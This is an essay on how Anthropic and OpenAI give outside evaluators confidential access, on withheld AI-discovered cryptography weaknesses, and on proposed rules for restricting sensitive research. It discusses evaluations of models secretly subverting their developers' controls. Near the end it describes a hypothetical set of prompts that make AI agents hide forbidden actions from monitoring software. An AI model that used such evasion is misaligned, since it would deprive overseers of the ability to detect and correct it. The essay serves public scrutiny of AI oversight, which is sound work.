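In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained why it gives outside evaluators access to confidential material. It wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some of the evidence behind them could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about its computing power and training. Outsiders can seldom tell which of these reasons explains a missing passage, but an evaluator who has read the passage can.

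OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models since GPT-4, and reviews what the testers want to publish for confidentiality and accuracy. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warned in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same.

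### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

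METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including the three kinds of information METR isn't supposed to see anyway. METR can tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. For example, it could write that Anthropic had cut a detail of a model's design, that the cut was unnecessary, and that one of METR's conclusions depended on the detail.

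Anthropic did not offer these strong publication rights immediately. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The limits on what METR can see may matter more. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. If METR does not see a model's architecture, it can report that, but it can't say whether seeing it would have changed its conclusions.

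Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level will see less than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If its review never appears, outsiders won't know whether SecureBio is slow or Anthropic has refused permission. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

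### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is coordinated disclosure, which makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use but less sense for a finding that the company has broken a promise, since the delay would then protect only the company.

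Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

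OpenAI agreed to give Apollo relevant code, data, training results and partly trained models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI may withhold material because sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but not because the material is unfavourable. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names.

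Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a worrying test result. If Apollo finds the result and the manager's reply in the records, it can report them. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the engineer's account.

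METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

The nonprofit laboratory Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Its access terms are the most detailed of the four. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it will give its complete findings to the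 Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

The interpretability company Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this sounded much like contract work. The work may well be useful, but it is closer to consultancy than to independent assessment.

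| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the readers? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person | OpenAI chose Goodfire |
| What may they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Material on four agreed claims | Material on one large training run | A handful of models, selected tests and records | The inner workings of models in training |
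| Who edits the report? | METR, with narrow redactions by Anthropic | Apollo, with redactions by OpenAI | METR, with redactions by OpenAI | Transluce, with redactions by OpenAI and nothing on internal-only models | Goodfire, with redactions by OpenAI |
| Can a reader tell that something is missing? | Yes, METR can describe and dispute cuts | Yes, Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions | Unclear | Yes, if cuts meaningfully affected the conclusions | Unclear |
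| Who pays? | Anthropic provides hardware and offices; any fee is unclear | OpenAI provides tools and computing; any fee is unclear | Unclear | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| How does access end? | Anthropic promised ongoing access but can withdraw it | After four months | Unclear | After six weeks, with a longer visit planned for 2027 | Unclear |

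### The argument over Apollo's access

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public while talks continued.

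Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to say who is right about the negotiations. But a single training run is clearly too little evidence to support Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Even a sample of internal use might not be enough. If models had made five such attempts and Apollo could read a random tenth of the records, it would have only a 41% chance of detecting at least one, even if it recognised every attempt it saw.

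Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The public would still learn something from such a report if Apollo explained what it had asked for and not received.

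### What readers can check in a redacted report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a reader can learn from a redacted document. The first, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR saw unredacted internal material, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. It judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. It also tried to indicate which of its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence.

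METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It read the unredacted text and judged the redactions on four criteria, including the general nature and scope of what was missing and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for removing it.

Readers of these reviews can see what kind of material is missing, follow the rest of the argument, and learn the opinion of people who saw the whole document. But they can't test whether the hidden evidence is as strong as METR thinks, so a mistake that METR misses is likely to go unnoticed.

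Redactions are also a poor measure of how much a company has held back. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on internal tests, a survey of how staff used the models and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Anthropic summarised the results without publishing all the evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

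The next report, in August 2026, shows what an evaluator can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

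METR was right that "not yet" was a poor summary. If the error in the 1.97 figure were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, there would be a 44% chance that the true value was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat, but not enough to justify the wording. Readers can make this criticism themselves once METR has told them about the private wording, but they can't recalculate the 1.97 because they don't have the figures behind it.

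### Dependence on the company

The most common complaint about these arrangements is that the evaluators need the company's goodwill. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had there. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss those inspectors because it dislikes their report.

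METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that conflict-of-interest rules would probably bar an accountant with similar ties from auditing a company. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR is well placed to meet the second condition because it reported funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, money from elsewhere doesn't reduce its dependence on Anthropic for access.

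So far the evaluators have not acted as if they feared losing that access. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report three weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and Apollo criticised OpenAI during its own pilot. This is encouraging, but companies choose their evaluators and can avoid anyone they expect to be too harsh. One researcher who welcomed METR's first review thought a biased choice of reviewer was a particularly large threat to the process, and that it was unclear how well the process would work once the risks and the pressure on everyone involved were greater.

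Access to confidential material is also less useful when there are too few evaluators to read it. When researchers from METR and another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they had so much material to examine that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

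### Confidentiality agreements and conversations with staff

Confidentiality agreements can stop an evaluator from warning the public. METR did some early work with AI companies entirely under nondisclosure agreements. Someone from METR later said the organization had wanted to dispel the idea that it oversaw all the labs and would tell everyone if something really concerning happened.

METR wrote a private report for each company that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It then wrote a public version, which included nonpublic facts only if the companies had approved their disclosure. Anthropic's October terms reverse this default by letting METR publish a fact unless it belongs to one of the restricted categories.

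At OpenAI, the strictest controls are on conversations. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that evaluators needed interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal chat. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees.

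A list of approved contacts reduces accidental leaks, but it also discourages employees who want to report a problem without the company knowing, and those are the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. OpenAI accused three safety researchers of mishandling sensitive information and dismissed them. According to thezvi, the three had worked closely on the outside investigation that summer, and he thought their dismissal might make colleagues more reluctant to talk. All three saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access after Altman had made that promise.

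The evaluators respond to restrictions on their work by publishing them along with the results. Apollo considered its right to do this essential to the pilot. Transluce will list what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, and explain how those decisions affected its conclusions. These disclosures can't replace missing evidence, but they stop a company from presenting a narrow check as a full one.

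Companies have reason to worry about outsiders' security. METR reported two incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Requiring evaluators to work on the company's devices, as OpenAI does, reduces this risk without restricting what they may publish.

### Researchers outside the circle

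A scientist anywhere can apply to IBBIS, but Anthropic and OpenAI pick their evaluators. A university researcher with better methods than METR's may never get to use them on the same evidence. Law does not yet do much to change this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues noted, doesn't define the word.

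Outsiders without access to confidential material can still review a company's published reasoning. One group reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and found that the assessment relied largely on subjective evidence. The group couldn't settle the question itself, so it asked for a third party with access to all the nonpublic data.

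The companies and evaluators both say more outside groups should have access. Anthropic is in early discussions with several more organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI plans to work with multiple groups that use different approaches, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce accepts that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight, and supports efforts to give more researchers access.

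Companies have good reason to keep each team small, since every reader could leak material and takes up employees' time. But a small team's members can change. Companies could reserve a place for a visiting academic and choose a new visitor each year. Former visitors would still know what they had read, so the number of people who know the secrets would grow, but slowly.

### Sharing between government institutes

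Government evaluators must also decide what to share with other governments. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes that test models from companies in their own countries, and both joined an international network of similar bodies. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed rules for what the two institutes should tell the rest of the network.

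For information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it might include sensitive capabilities research or a company's property, and whether a leak could increase risks to national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information. If either is a clear yes, the institute should keep the information from the network for now, though it might tell a trusted ally. The institute should decide the remaining cases individually.

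| Thurnherr's category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default ("No Brainers") | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Judge case by case ("Gray Area") | Preliminary safety research, forecasts of AI capabilities, detailed testing methods, test results once a model is on the market |
| Withhold by default ("High Trust") | Test results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, trade secrets |

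A test result can move from the third category to the second when the company releases the model. This gives the strictest rule a natural end, which many of the private arrangements lack. The result may still be unsafe to share, because its details could embarrass the company or show attackers where to look for weaknesses.

Thurnherr's strongest argument for caution is that the institutes depend on companies' cooperation. A company that learns its secrets are circulating among foreign governments may stop volunteering them, and even an institute with the legal power to demand information may not know what to ask for. Too much sharing could also lead every institute to adopt the same methods and make the same mistakes. But too little sharing means that scarce staff duplicate each other's work and companies face different expectations in each country. Thurnherr acknowledges that the framework's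 categories are broad and that it will need frequent revision.

The two institutes had already worked together more closely than the wider network. They tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results in November 2024 as their first joint evaluation. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that they told the public how well the model did on biological and computer security tasks and that its safeguards could fail. This fits Thurnherr's advice, since two close allies shared sensitive access and everyone else got the results later.

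The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both still work with companies under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Details of an unfixed flaw like these would belong in Thurnherr's most restricted category, but the developer needs them to repair the product.

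Thurnherr also thought the British and American institutes might lose their information advantage over the rest of the network. That is more likely now that nonprofits work inside the companies, because any government can read what METR and Apollo publish.

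## The withheld cryptography findings of 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government but did not tell the public which systems were weak or how they had found the flaws. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks on cryptographic systems with full technical details.

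Cryptography keeps messages private and shows who sent them. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so a single discovery about one of them can weaken every system that relies on it.

### The attacks Anthropic published in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two results from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only vetted organisations could use. The first was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a way of proving who sent a message or wrote a program. The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK as protection against quantum computers, future machines that could solve some of the problems behind today's cryptography. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find the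 attack, which halved HAWK's effective key strength. For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

The second result concerned AES, the standard cipher for scrambling data since 2001. The version Mythos studied normally has ten rounds, and researchers often attack shortened versions to measure its safety margin. Mythos sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack is still far too slow to carry out.

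Neither result affected any product in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies of its paper to the US government and to companies, and announced the attack through NIST's public mailing list when it published. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

This was coordinated disclosure, the usual procedure in computer security, in which the finder publishes the details once users can install a fix or an agreed delay has passed. Bitcoin's developers followed it in October for a bug that an AI scan had found, patching it before the public heard of it.

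The procedure works best when one group can fix the problem quickly. If the problem is in mathematics that browsers, banks and armies all use, no single company can send everyone a patch. In a July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate practical consequences. It said academia, government and industry would need to help answer, but there was still no agreed answer four months later.

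### Two weeks of secrecy in November

Anthropic's next results concerned lattice cryptography, the basis of two new NIST standards designed to resist quantum computers. The company sent its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The main result was a new quantum attack that would be much slower than existing methods at the key sizes used in practice.

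Rumours spread before the papers came out. On 29 November, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers who advise on how to disclose cryptographic breaks. *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (The Block, 2026) reports that the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday and that some readers took it as a sign that a major announcement was coming. The engineer then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic.

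The same day, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a scrambled fingerprint of the paper's title. Such a fingerprint can later prove that someone knew a text, but anyone can test guesses against it. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, someone had worked out the title by 7:10 the next morning.

The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Others blamed the public. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, Knodel (2026) wished that everyone had waited patiently and found it ironic that a group formed to give calm advice had itself set off speculation.

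The critics have the better case. Two weeks of private checking was reasonable, since an error in the papers could have caused more confusion than the rumours did. But during the second week, Anthropic could have said that it knew of no danger from this work to systems in use, without telling attackers anything useful.

### What the companies and the government said

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It told operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The NSA called the threat significant, but in a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity bodies the same day, it said that recent AI advances posed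 no "immediate and widespread threat".

ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented the two statements as a disagreement, but quoted security researcher Steve Povolny, who thought they were about different questions. Attackers may be unable to break well-built encryption today but still record messages to decrypt in a few years. An organisation that must keep secrets for decades therefore has a problem even if nobody can read them yet.

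Many people assumed the NSA was referring to Anthropic's lattice papers. A US official said it was a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The companies confirmed this on 5 December.

According to the companies' joint statement on OpenAI's website, researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

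The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, a request the statement does not mention. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on German and British reporting, describes a narrower request to confine the research to small teams working closely with the agency. The NSA did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

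The companies wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this as an apparent sign that their tests were continuing. But a company could continue testing with a smaller team, so the sentence does not show whether they rejected the NSA's request or accepted part of it.

They credited the point to Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slower research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Defenders also need the research to learn whether the replacements are sound. If the companies had stopped in the summer, engineers would know less about the lattice methods they are now moving to.

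Her argument is convincing against a general pause, but less so against a limit on who does the work. Every new attack is another secret that a spy could steal, and a small team is easier to protect than a large one. The drawback of the NSA's version is that the agency would be closely involved in what the teams study and publish.

### Why the companies treated the two sets differently

Publishing the attack on HAWK put no users at risk, because nobody depended on the scheme yet. Its designers had submitted it so that other people would look for flaws, and publication let NIST's reviewers judge the attack. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people use now, so an attacker with the method might be able to do harm before users could replace the affected cryptography.

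Replacing cryptography is slow. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. Owners of equipment with cryptography built into its hardware may have to buy new machines. The Paraphrase team could hold its paper until DNA companies had updated their software, but waiting for the whole internet to update would take many years.

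Defenders also don't need the method, because the remedy already exists. An engineer who hears only that the older systems are weaker than expected can start installing NIST's post-quantum standards. Publishing the method would therefore greatly help attackers but do little for most defenders. If those standards had shared the weakness, outside cryptographers would have needed the details to design something better, and the case for withholding the method would have been much weaker.

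Google had given a similar warning earlier in 2026, when it improved a quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curve cryptography, a widely used family of methods. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) reports that Google kept the algorithm private and published a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that it had the algorithm without revealing it. Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare set themselves a deadline of 2029 for replacing their older cryptography. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that Cloudflare moved its deadline to 2027 after the December warning. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027.

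Even a vague warning gives a rival laboratory a shorter list of places to look. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's advice as a possible reason to abandon certain 256-bit elliptic curves sooner. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that this was his interpretation of indirect wording and that the NSA has not confirmed it. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that the concern covered anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common cryptographic method.

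The most useful hint may be that there is something to find. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, it would not seriously try because it thought the task was impossible. It began to make progress after a researcher pointed out that models tend to give up for this reason. After December, any rival can know that an AI model can find weaknesses in the cryptography people use.

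The companies have not said when they will publish the methods. If the weakness affects encryption, the end of the migration may be too early, because an adversary who recorded messages in 2026 could still read them with a method published in 2035. If it affects only signatures, the danger largely ends when people stop accepting the old signatures.

### How long the secret might last

The main objection to secrecy is that other laboratories' models can probably find the same weaknesses. Two companies have already made such discoveries separately. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the *same* weakness, which would be much stronger evidence that others will find it. The exact dates would also help, since identical discoveries a week apart would suggest a much shorter-lived secret than identical discoveries six months apart. But rivals might also learn from the dates how capable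 a model has to be to make such a discovery, which is a plausible reason for withholding them.

Software security has already had this problem. Maintainers of free software can ignore most bug reports, but Valsorda writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that he used to tell new members of his security team to treat confidential reports of security flaws differently. The finder was doing them a favour by not publishing, so they owed the finder a prompt reply and credit. In June 2026, he argued that this had changed because anyone could get the same results from a language model.

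Bug reports for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, provide some evidence for his view. *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026) says that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a *day* by March 2026. Most were now correct. Different people were also reporting the same bug every day, which had never happened before. Keeping such a bug secret protects users much less if several strangers already know it. Secrecy also takes more work. Open Source Security's *06 rules of security* (2026) estimates from experience, without data, that a confidential report takes at least ten times as much effort as an ordinary bug.

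Valsorda's argument applies only partly to the December findings. Anyone can use a public model to examine the Linux kernel, but the cryptographic weaknesses were found with models that the companies had not released. Fewer people can repeat that work, at least until public models catch up or someone removes their safeguards. But the findings have to stay secret for years, while a software flaw may need to stay secret for only a few weeks.

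A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose five other laboratories are able to find the weakness, and each has the same independent chance $q$ of doing so in any month. The probability that none has found it after $t$ months is

$$(1-q)^{5t}$$

| Monthly chance for each laboratory | Nobody else has found it by the end of June 2027 | Nobody else has found it by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
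| 0.5% | 84% | 29% |
| 2% | 49% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 17% | Almost zero |

The monthly chances are invented, and the real ones will probably rise as models improve. Still, secrecy has a fair chance of protecting a company that finishes by mid-2027, unless rediscovery is very easy. It probably won't protect an agency that waits for its 2030 deadline. The objection is right that secrecy only provides time, but defenders need that time and can use it if someone tells them to hurry.

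The time to respond may run out without defenders noticing, because an intelligence agency or criminal group that finds the weakness has every reason to keep it secret. Defenders therefore can't wait for a sign that someone else has found it.

### What outside cryptographers can check

After the July publication, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that checking results had become the bottleneck. He thought models can produce real discoveries but are much better at producing convincing false ones.

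The HAWK attack was easy to check because its code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had provided as a challenge, and either recovers the key or doesn't. The AES attack would take far too long to run, so people have to check the reasoning on paper. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident in a method that Claude had found in a week. Green still wasn't sure how much of the improvement was real. A proof that a computer can check helps, but a human expert often has to confirm that it proves the intended theorem.

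The lattice papers received the fullest outside review. Members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group saw drafts, and the group published its own assessment the day the papers came out. The group urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

Outsiders have only the word of people who know more about the December findings. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid. His statement is useful confirmation from a second government, but engineers cannot learn from it how much the discovery weakens any system. Kobeissi took the warnings seriously, but Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that he saw no public evidence that 256-bit curves were broken. The companies' statement mentions no review by independent cryptographers.

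If either company has an attack that it can run, outside cryptographers could test it without the method being published. They could create keys for several systems, keep them secret and ask the company to recover them, which would be hard to fake. The result would have to stay confidential because it would show which systems were vulnerable. If the discovery is only a theoretical saving, like the AES result, somebody has to read the mathematics. A few members of the review group could do this under the same restrictions as the companies' own staff, then publish a short opinion on how serious the discovery is.

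Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had asked AI companies in November to let academic cryptographers use their best models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Lists of failed attacks would help engineers choose which systems to trust. But while the December findings are secret, a complete list of the systems that withstood attack would reveal which ones didn't. The companies could safely begin by listing the post-quantum standards, which they have already said are unaffected.

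### Telling one government first

The US government was a sensible first contact in several ways. Both companies are American, and the NSA has the authority to require changes to military systems and cryptographers who can assess the findings. But the NSA also breaks codes, and it may benefit if foreign governments keep using a weak system for a little longer. The Intercept's *NYU Accidentally Exposed Military Code-breaking Computer Project to Entire Internet* (2017) describes a supercomputer almost certainly intended for the NSA's code-breaking, and explains that such agencies hide their advances to avoid speeding up an arms race in cryptography.

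There is no public evidence that the NSA used the findings or delayed the warning. But because the companies have withheld the discovery dates, outsiders can't tell whether the agency knew about the findings for days or months before it issued the warning. Governments can also lose secrets. The documents about the supercomputer had been on a New York University server, where anyone on the internet could download them.

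Some large companies were told next. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) relays reports that firms including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare received briefings and asked the government for more detail. Briefing these firms reaches many users quickly because they run much of the internet. Smaller companies and most other countries had to rely on the public warning. Bitcoin fell as much as 14% the day after the warning, according to Infobae's *CEO de Cloudflare advierte que la inteligencia artificial, y no la computación* (2026), so early knowledge could also have been worth a lot of money.

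British officials evidently knew something by early December, but no one has reported when they learned it or from whom. Telling several countries' cyber defence agencies at once would reduce any one government's advantage. It would also add people who might leak the findings, and some agencies would share the NSA's conflict of interest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, which also breaks codes. An independent panel such as the review group would not have that conflict. If it received the findings at the same time as the NSA, it could at least object when a warning was taking too long.

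## Proposed rules for deciding what to restrict

OpenAI and Anthropic consulted one government about what to withhold from their cryptography findings. An outside cryptographer who thought they were withholding too much had nobody to appeal to. Several researchers have proposed rules that would give outsiders a role in such decisions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) sets out a detailed procedure as part of a code of eight principles for alignment researchers. Under the code, openness is the default and authors should justify each exception.

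### Four levels of disclosure

Navaie arranges the exceptions on a "disclosure ladder":

| Level | What readers get |
|---|---|
| L0: Public | Code, testing programs, overall results, a summary of what remains uncertain, and data where the law allows |
| L1: Public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks; the authors record why they removed them |
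| L2: Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only for vetted outsiders who will try to repeat the result or break it |
| L3: Delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why it is restricted, then the material itself once the risk has fallen or a defence exists |

Controlled access is probably the most useful level, because it lets strangers check a result without making it public. Biologists have shared material this way without a formal code. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues describe how the discoverers of a new botulinum toxin left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but gave it to colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. Navaie does not say who would vet readers or what readers would have to promise. IBBIS had to do a good deal of work to settle those questions.

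The ladder is meant to separate the evidence for a result from the dangerous material behind it. Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how to make the drug. The separation works less well for the training method that saves a third of the computing power. The evidence for it is a graph of a model reaching the same skill with less computing power, and rivals could learn from the graph alone that such a method exists. Even the strictest level requires a public notice, so a researcher who wanted to hide that her result exists, as Conjecture's rules allowed, could not follow the code.

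### One result before the committee

For each restriction, Navaie proposes a committee of at least three people: the head of the project, a safety reviewer who did not work on it, and an outside expert. The committee would fill in and sign a five-part form, and any missing part would be a reason to refuse the restriction.

Suppose a university team discovers instructions that make AI agents hide forbidden actions from the monitoring software several companies use. The team has a paper explaining the weakness, 300 working prompts and a program that writes more of them. Its committee might fill in the form like this:

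1. **Threat model.** Criminals who already use AI agents could copy the prompts and steal customer data without setting off an alarm. Many of them could use the prompts, but few could have devised them.
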